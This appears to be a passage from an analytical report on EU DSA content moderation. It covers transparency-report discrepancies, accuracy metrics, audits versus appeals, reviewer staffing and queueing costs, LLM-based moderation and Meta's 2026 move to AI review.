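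*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. It compares all 630.27 million statements of reasons that the eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the first reports on the new template.

Platforms' reports and statements contradict each other about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their 237 million statements as fully automated. Pinterest's report attributes a very high share of its decisions to software alone, but 99% of its statements describe only partly automated decisions about posts that software had not detected. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation but also reported deciding practically all these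 cases on the day users created the content, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

Even the number of decisions differs. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their own rules.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
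| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, without adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

For actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, Snapchat instead recorded more in the database (1,755,538) than in its report (2,961). Some statements also arrived late, although the DSA requires platforms to submit them without undue delay. The median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X.

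The comparison cannot establish which source is right or why they differ. Platforms may count actions or interpret "automated" differently, and the comparison cannot detect actions that a platform left out of both sources. Still, the database alone is not a reliable basis for estimating how much moderation is automated, so Papaevangelou and Votta's finding also calls for caution. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from around the 2024 European elections and found that early concerns about the database persisted a year after its launch.

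### How high accuracy can hide misses

The new template has fields for accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave posts up. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the platforms' own overall figures.

| Platform, from lowest recall to highest | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, without adverts | 0.15% | 86.4% | 98.9% |
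| Facebook | 52% | 96% | 100% |
| Instagram | 73% | 97% | 100% |
| LinkedIn | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| Pinterest | 93% | 96% | 92% |
| TikTok | 93.8% | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Snapchat | 95% | 94% | 84% |
| X | 98.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| YouTube, adverts | 99.96% | 96.3% | 97.7% |

Facebook reported perfect accuracy even though its software missed 48% of violations. Both figures can be correct when violations are rare. Suppose users upload a million posts, of which 50 break a rule. The software removes 26 of these and one permitted post, so its recall is 52% and its precision is 96%. Because it made only 25 mistakes in a million decisions, its accuracy is 99.9975%, which rounds to 100%, but software that removed nothing would still score 99.995%.

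YouTube's recall of 0.15% is stranger, because it means that the software caught only 15 of every 10,000 violations. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of those posts broke a rule, and software that did nothing would have been almost as accurate. YouTube may have defined recall unusually, perhaps by counting as misses the violations that people or other tools caught. The very large gap between its recall for users' posts and its recall for adverts makes an unusual definition plausible, but the figures alone cannot confirm it.

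For this reason, Wei and colleagues argued that "accuracy" in the DSA should be read as precision and recall. Publishing the four underlying counts (correct removals, wrongful removals, misses, and posts correctly left up) would be better still, because anyone could then calculate all three measures.

Platforms were also supposed to report the measures separately for each of the 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did. X covered seven languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. The paper is inconsistent about whether LinkedIn reported by language or by country.

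### Figures from different populations

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives estimated precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. The same services reported precision of 96% and 97% under the DSA, but the two sets of figures cover different decisions, so they may not conflict.

| Figure for Facebook | What it covers | Period |
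|---|---|---|
| More than 90% of removals correct | Removals worldwide, by software or people | July–September 2025 |
| 96% of removals correct | Automated removals, as reported under the DSA | July–December 2025 |
| 4.1% of automated actions reversed | Facebook and Instagram together, in the EU | January–June 2025 |
| 5.9% to 24.7% of automated actions reversed, depending on language | Users' posts on Facebook, in the EU | January–June 2025 |

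The overall reversal figure of 4.1% is lower than the figure for any of the 24 languages, probably because it includes accounts. The language figures cover only users' posts on Facebook. Facebook's software closed 105 million accounts in the EU in those six months, nearly all under its rules on account integrity, and the company restored relatively few of them.

A change in the mix of cases can also make a system look better. Suppose software is right in 99% of spam removals and 80% of harassment removals. If spam makes up half the removals, overall precision is 89.5%. If a wave of spam raises that share to 80%, precision rises to 95.2%, although the software has not improved at either task.

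The same caution applies to Meta's later figures. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Instagram appears to have improved considerably since the previous autumn. To confirm that, Meta would have to hold the labelling constant and either show the results for each policy and language or recalculate the later figure using the earlier mix of removals. In late 2025 Meta attributed apparent increases in nudity and violent content largely to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work.

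### Judging systems or single cases

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argued in the Harvard Law Review in 2022 that regulators should judge moderation as a system. In her view, lawmakers think of a platform as a court that applies rules to one post at a time, so they try to fix mistakes by giving each user an explanation and an appeal. She argues that this overlooks the decisions that matter most, such as where to set a threshold, which languages to staff and how to rank posts. A platform that handles billions of posts will always make mistakes, and someone has to decide which kinds it should make more often. Douek wants regulators to review those choices through regular plans and audits, look for patterns across many complaints, and have platforms separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying.

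When users appeal fewer than one removal in ten, most wrongful removals remain in place even if every appeal is decided correctly. An audit can find these mistakes, as well as violating posts that the system missed, which their authors have no reason to report.

The main objection to relying on statistics is that they give the wronged person no remedy. Even if Google had published an excellent precision figure in 2021, the father who photographed his son for a doctor would still have lost his account. Wei and colleagues favour statistical measures, but they describe each wrongful removal as an individual violation of freedom of expression. On this view, a platform owes every affected user a correction, however few mistakes it makes with other people.

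An overall figure can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose 1% of a platform's removals are in a small language and half of those are wrong, while 96% of its other removals are correct. Overall precision is 95.5%, so the platform meets a 95% target despite being wrong half the time in the small language. A single appeal may be the first sign of this. Agarwal and colleagues' check also depends on such appeals, so there is nothing to count if nobody can contest a decision.

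Douek's argument is stronger as a guide to where regulators should look than as a reason to limit appeals. Audits and appeals compete for reviewers' time, but each can make the other more useful. Staff who find a wrongful removal in an audit can restore the post and search for others with the same cause, and they can use successful appeals to decide what to audit next. When a minor restriction affects millions of people, an extra hour of review will usually do more good in an audit, but a user who has been permanently banned needs someone to examine the case, whatever the average error rate.

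### What a checkable report must contain

The DSA requires platforms to disclose their accuracy and how they calculated it, but it does not require them to set a target beforehand that they could miss. Platforms can also base their accuracy figure on complaints, as Meta did in early 2025 when it used the share of automated actions it later reversed. Complaints then cannot be used as an independent check on the figure, because they are its only source.

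Agarwal and colleagues propose a minimum set of disclosures. The table adapts their list, adds an audit sample and fills in invented figures.

| What the report gives | Invented example | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact population and dates | German posts that software removed as hate speech, January–March | To compare like with like |
| Removals, and how many users could appeal | 200,000 and 190,000 | To see whether appeals could reveal a missed target |
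| Reversals of those same removals, whenever they happened | 9,000 | To calculate the minimum number of errors |
| Confirmed misses | 12,000 | To limit what the platform can claim about recall |
| Target, and the date it was set | At most 5% wrongful removals, set on 1 December | To rule out a target chosen to fit the result |
| Source of each accuracy figure | Random sample of 3,460 removals, 311 of them wrong | To tell measurement from assertion |
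| Assumed share of reversals that were not corrections | 10% | To test the conclusion with a different assumption |
| Result of the appeals check | No missed target found | To separate this from "uninformative" |

To keep a company from setting itself an easy target, the paper would require it to use the same target its managers use internally and to publish a reason for any change. Separate targets for every policy and language would also create a lot of work, so the paper would require them only where there are enough cases for the check to be useful.

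In the example, appeals show that at least 8,100 removals were wrong, or about 4%, within the 5% target. But the sample puts the error rate at about 9%, plus or minus one point, so the platform missed its target by a wide margin. The sample also implies that nearly 10,000 wrongly removed posts are still down, and staff now know where to look for them.

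## Working out the staff, time and cost

Prior review, appeals and audits all draw on the same limited supply of reviewers' hours. One formula gives a rough estimate of how many people each of them needs:

reviewers = cases × share reviewed × minutes per case ÷ (60 × productive hours per reviewer).

Productive hours are the hours a reviewer spends on cases. A full-time employee has about 1,040 paid hours in half a year, but holidays, illness, training and breaks from disturbing material may leave only 800 for review.

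### Four review policies

The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied submitted 630 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025. In the same months, very large platforms decided 45.3 million complaints with known outcomes, by Maynard's count. The table applies the formula to these totals. The minutes, the 5% share of uncertain cases and the 800 hours are assumptions.

| Policy | Cases | Minutes each | Hours | Reviewers | Wages for the half-year |
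|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every restriction | 630 million | 1 | 10.5 million | 13,100 | $246 million |
| Review uncertain cases (5%) | 31.5 million | 2 | 1.05 million | 1,300 | $25 million |
| Review appeals only | 45.3 million | 5 | 3.8 million | 4,700 | $88 million |
| Review samples only | 664,000 | 10 | 111,000 | 140 | $2.6 million |

The sample row assumes that each of the eight platforms audits 24 languages to within one percentage point, and that two people each spend five minutes on every case. The complaints cover a different set of platforms from the restrictions, including shopping services such as Amazon and SHEIN, and some complaints are about posts that a platform left up. Dividing the number of complaints by the number of restrictions therefore does not give an appeal rate.

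The wages assume $18 an hour, the minimum that Facebook announced in May 2019 for content reviewers employed by its contractors in most US cities. In February 2022, Time magazine reported that some of Facebook's reviewers in Kenya took home as little as $1.50 an hour. At that rate, the first row would fall to about $20 million. Both rates are old, and neither includes the cost of managers, offices, training or counselling, so a platform should substitute its own costs.

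Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Meta's figures of about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion Facebook posts a month in 2023. To review every post, each reviewer would have had to check four million a month. Reviewing only the restrictions, for one minute each, would be expensive but possible. However, one minute is too short for many disputes about context, so a platform that spent $246 million on these reviews might get little more than routine approval of the software's decisions.

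### Changing the assumptions

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the time spent on each case. Reviewing every restriction would require 3,900 people at 18 seconds per case, the time Snapchat's moderators took to judge a text post, and 65,600 people at five minutes per case.

Successful appeals also tend to take more investigative steps than failed ones. If granting an appeal takes ten minutes and rejecting one takes three, the average at a 39.1% success rate is 5.7 minutes, and the appeals row rises to 5,400 reviewers. Setting a three-minute target would then save money mainly by cutting short the appeals that users ought to win.

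Clearer notices and simpler forms could double the number of complaints. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would require 9,400 reviewers. A platform that bases its budget on last year's complaints may therefore be unable to afford to make appealing easier.

Each language adds staff to round-the-clock review, even if only a handful of cases arrive in it each night. Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night for half a year takes 4,368 hours, or about 5.5 people. Doing so in all 24 official EU languages takes 131 people. A platform can reduce this number by hiring people who speak several languages, or by promising round-the-clock review only for urgent cases.

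### Why delay rises so steeply

Having enough reviewers for an average day does not prevent long waits, because cases arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = average review time × load ÷ (1 − load).

The load is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming cases would fill. The waits below assume that reviews take five minutes on average.

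| Load | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

Raising the load from 90% to 99% of capacity means a tenth more work but makes the wait 11 times as long. Above 100%, the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts. A team that can review 100 cases an hour but receives 110 will be 80 cases behind after an eight-hour shift.

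Larger teams can answer cases faster at the same load. When ten reviewers share one queue at a 90% load, cases wait only about three minutes on average. If each of the ten speaks a different language and has a separate queue, the average wait rises to 45 minutes. Reviewers of less common languages therefore need more idle time than their colleagues if their users are to get equally fast answers, and a manager who cuts this idle time as waste will make those users wait longer.

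A fixed threshold sends the same kinds of cases to reviewers whether the queue is empty or full. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes the queue into account. The software refers a case to a person only if

weight × expected harm without review ≥ number of similar cases already waiting.

The expected harm is the harm likely to result from the better automatic choice, leaving the post up or removing it, over the time people would view the post. In the earlier routing example, a miss counted as 10 units of harm and a wrongful removal as 5. A post with a 30% chance of breaking the rule has an expected harm of 3, and one with a 95% chance has an expected harm of 0.25. With a weight of 10, the first post goes to a reviewer if no more than 30 similar posts are waiting, and the second only if no more than two are. The software therefore decides more cases alone during a rush, and reviewers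 can also check some of its confident decisions in quiet hours.

The researchers tested the rule in a simulation with nine reviewers on duty four-fifths of the time and two for the rest. Even nine reviewers could handle only three-quarters of the new posts. The rule performed close to a benchmark that took the limited capacity into account. Fixed policies did much worse, as did a policy that adjusted to the expected number of posts and reviewers but ignored the actual queue. A platform therefore needs to connect its routing software to the live queue as well as the staff rota.

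In a second simulation, the software never learned to remove posts from a category in which 95% were harmful. Reviewers' decisions also train the software, but only on the cases they receive, and no posts from this category reached a reviewer because another category always had the longer queue. The researchers solved this by reserving a priority place for one case at a time from any category the software had learned too little about.

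Their model assumes that reviewers are always right and that a post does the same harm every hour it is online. In practice, new posts usually deserve priority because they lose their audience fastest, while old posts can often wait. The median item that Pinterest restricted in late 2025 was 372 days old, according to Trujillo and colleagues, so an hour's delay for prior review would have made little difference in many of those cases.

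### YouTube in spring 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube to send many of its reviewers home. YouTube said in a blog post that August that it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and chose to remove too much. It accepted less accurate removals for sensitive subjects such as child safety and violent extremism. YouTube's transparency reports give these approximate figures.

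| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled and reinstatements almost quadrupled, though some of the increase may have come from changes in what people uploaded. Users contested just under 3% of removals in both periods, even though an appeal was twice as likely to succeed in the second. Most people whose videos YouTube wrongly removed may not have known that their chances had improved.

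With fewer reviewers available, YouTube sensibly moved extra staff to appeals. At five minutes each, 325,000 appeals would occupy about 68 reviewers for three months. Spending one minute checking each of the 11.4 million removals beforehand would have taken 475 reviewers over the same three months. Relying on appeals needed fewer reviewers largely because 97% of the affected users did not appeal.

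In September 2020, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was giving more decisions back to human reviewers.

### What people and models cost per case

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The reviewers and models looked for drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death and conflict; or content for children, in at most the first minute of each video. All the authors worked for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep adverts away from unsuitable videos.

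The human reviews cost $974, or 65 cents a video. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the cheaper of the two best-scoring models, cost $28, or just under 2 cents a video. The human reviewers had a precision of 98% and a recall of 97%, compared with 87% and 95% for the model. The first two rows below show the approximate number of mistakes at these rates. The third estimates the results if people checked only the videos the model had flagged, assuming that their mistakes were independent of the model's.

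| Method | Cost | Videos wrongly flagged | Videos missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | $974 | 16 | 25 |
| Model alone | $28 | 117 | 41 |
| People check what the model flags | $612 | 3 | 65 |

Using people instead of the model costs $946 more and prevents about 117 mistakes, or roughly $8 for each mistake prevented. That is too much to prevent a misplaced advert but very little to prevent a wrongful account ban. Having people check the videos the model flags prevents nearly all the wrongful flags, but it leaves more misses than either of the other methods because a violation is missed if either the model or the reviewers overlook it.

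The comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers, because a senior colleague judged their accuracy by checking a sample of their work. The cost of human review includes only time spent reviewing, and the cost of the models leaves out the engineers who run them. The models are now old, so a new test might well show a smaller gap in accuracy. All of them did worse on non-English videos, which is a reason to repeat the test separately for each language.

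*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the cases in which human review is worth the money. Its nine authors, seven of whom worked for Zefr, trained a small model to predict when a language model's answer was wrong, so that only doubtful answers would go to reviewers. This balanced cost and accuracy better than existing measures of a model's confidence did.

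The team calculated the cost of an error from the customers that Zefr might lose, and set the cost of a review at about 64% of that. If the two costs are compared directly, an accurate review is worthwhile only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. The paper's formula lowers this threshold to 32% because it counts a cost for each error the system misses and a saving for each one it catches, which counts the same loss twice. Under either threshold, an answer with a one-in-four chance of being wrong would go unreviewed.

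A social network should not copy that price, because its customers are mainly advertisers, while wrongful removals harm its users. If counting that harm made an error ten times as expensive, the plain comparison would justify a review whenever the chance of an error exceeded 6.4%.

A third design accepts a model's label when the model is confident and uses human reviewers only when it is unsure. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a live system of this kind, in which one person also labels each uncertain video and a second person votes if the first disagrees with the model. If the model is unsure about 20% of videos and the first person disagrees in 30% of those, the system needs 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26 human reviews per video. The developers did not replace the second person with another model because additional models often gave the same label as the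 first model, which made the vote pointless.

### Meta's plan and its employees' account

Under a March 2026 plan, Meta would shift enforcement to newer AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. Several companies had supplied it with moderators, Accenture among them, according to Bloomberg. Meta said it would introduce the systems only after they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It said people would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

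The new systems have an advantage over human teams in handling many languages. Meta says they work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that it can add capacity in any language when needed. If the systems are accurate enough, this would end the long queues for less common languages.

By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that Meta used to send to human reviewers, the Financial Times reported. Summaries of that report differ on Meta's next goal. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes a goal of 90% of all content review by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) limits the goal to certain formats, as does *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The Chinese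 article adds that the change could save billions of dollars a year. At $18 an hour, 15,000 reviewers would earn only about $560 million a year, so savings of billions would have to include much more, such as the review of adverts, contractors' overheads and other staff.

*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change had been "a mess". They said that some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size and others no longer existed. According to the employees, the AI systems misjudged nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected, even if they knew someone at the company.

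Meta replied that, on average, the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, the same figures it has cited in answer to complaints about wrongful bans. It has not said how many mistakes the people made. Even with a 13% lower error rate, the systems would make about as many mistakes as people if they made 15% more decisions.

Meta and its employees could both be right. In the invented example below, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 20% more in hard cases.

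| Cases | Share of all cases | People's error rate | AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 24% |
| All | 100% | 6.5% | 5.6% |

Employees who deal with complaints would mostly see the hard cases. The Guardian's sources are anonymous and may not be typical. They also work at a company that cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, in spring 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Even so, to answer their complaint, Meta would have to publish error rates by language and type of case, not just an average, and how long users wait for a person to decide an appeal.

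Before a company cuts a review team because software has taken over some of its cases, it should measure how long the remaining cases take. Suppose a team is busy 80% of the time, the software takes over half its cases, and the company dismisses half the reviewers. The load stays at 80% only if the remaining cases take no longer on average than before. If the software takes the easy ones and the average review takes 25% longer, the load reaches 100% and the backlog starts to grow.

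### The people who do the reviewing

Cheap review can harm moderators' health. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other psychological harm. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya. They had taken part in a legal case against Meta and its contractor, so their diagnoses do not show how common PTSD is among moderators.

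Meta cites repetitive review of graphic material as an example of work AI should take over. This would spare many people from that work, but it would also end jobs, and the remaining moderators may see a higher proportion of disturbing and difficult cases. A fair budget has to allow them longer breaks. If these reduce each moderator's productive time from 800 hours to 700, reviewing every restriction would take 15,000 people instead of 13,100. A budget that omits the longer breaks would be lower, but moderators would have less time to recover.

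### Small platforms and fixed costs

The DSA exempts small companies from running a complaint system, taking part in out-of-court disputes and publishing moderation reports, unless their service is a very large platform. They still have to accept notices of illegal content and give users a statement of reasons. The exemption keeps small services affordable to run, but their users may have no one to appeal to except a court.

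Once a company outgrows the exemption, it has 12 months before the duties for online platforms apply. Suppose it then receives 2,000 complaints in half a year. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 167 hours, or about a fifth of one reviewer's time. An audit in a single language with a one-point margin of error takes 577 hours, more than three times as long, because a small platform needs a sample almost as large as a big platform does. The company could accept a five-point margin instead, which would reduce the audit to about 23 hours.

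Large platforms can spread the cost of audits, software and round-the-clock staffing over far more cases, and their bigger teams have shorter queues. But they also have extra duties, including annual independent audits and a supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Cheap language models also reduce small platforms' disadvantage, since they can buy automated review by the item instead of building their own classifiers.

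The fees of out-of-court bodies are a fairly small cost for very large platforms. The DSA requires these fees to be reasonable and no higher than the body's costs. A platform pays them if it loses, and normally cannot recover them from a user who acted in good faith if it wins. Maynard counts 7,770 disputes that reached a decision in late 2025. At an assumed $200 each, they would have cost the very large platforms about $1.6 million.

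The fees also give platforms little reason to handle complaints better. With one outside dispute for every 3,000 complaints, the expected fee is about 7 cents per complaint, while a five-minute internal review costs about $2 in wages. A platform that considered only these two costs would reject complaints without reading them and pay the occasional fee, so regulators cannot rely on the fees to make platforms review complaints properly.

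Small platforms could share reviewers. Ten companies that each need a Maltese speaker for a few hours a week could share the cost of one, and larger groups could afford reviewers on nights and weekends. The reviewers would need to know each company's rules and have the authority to restore posts on its service.
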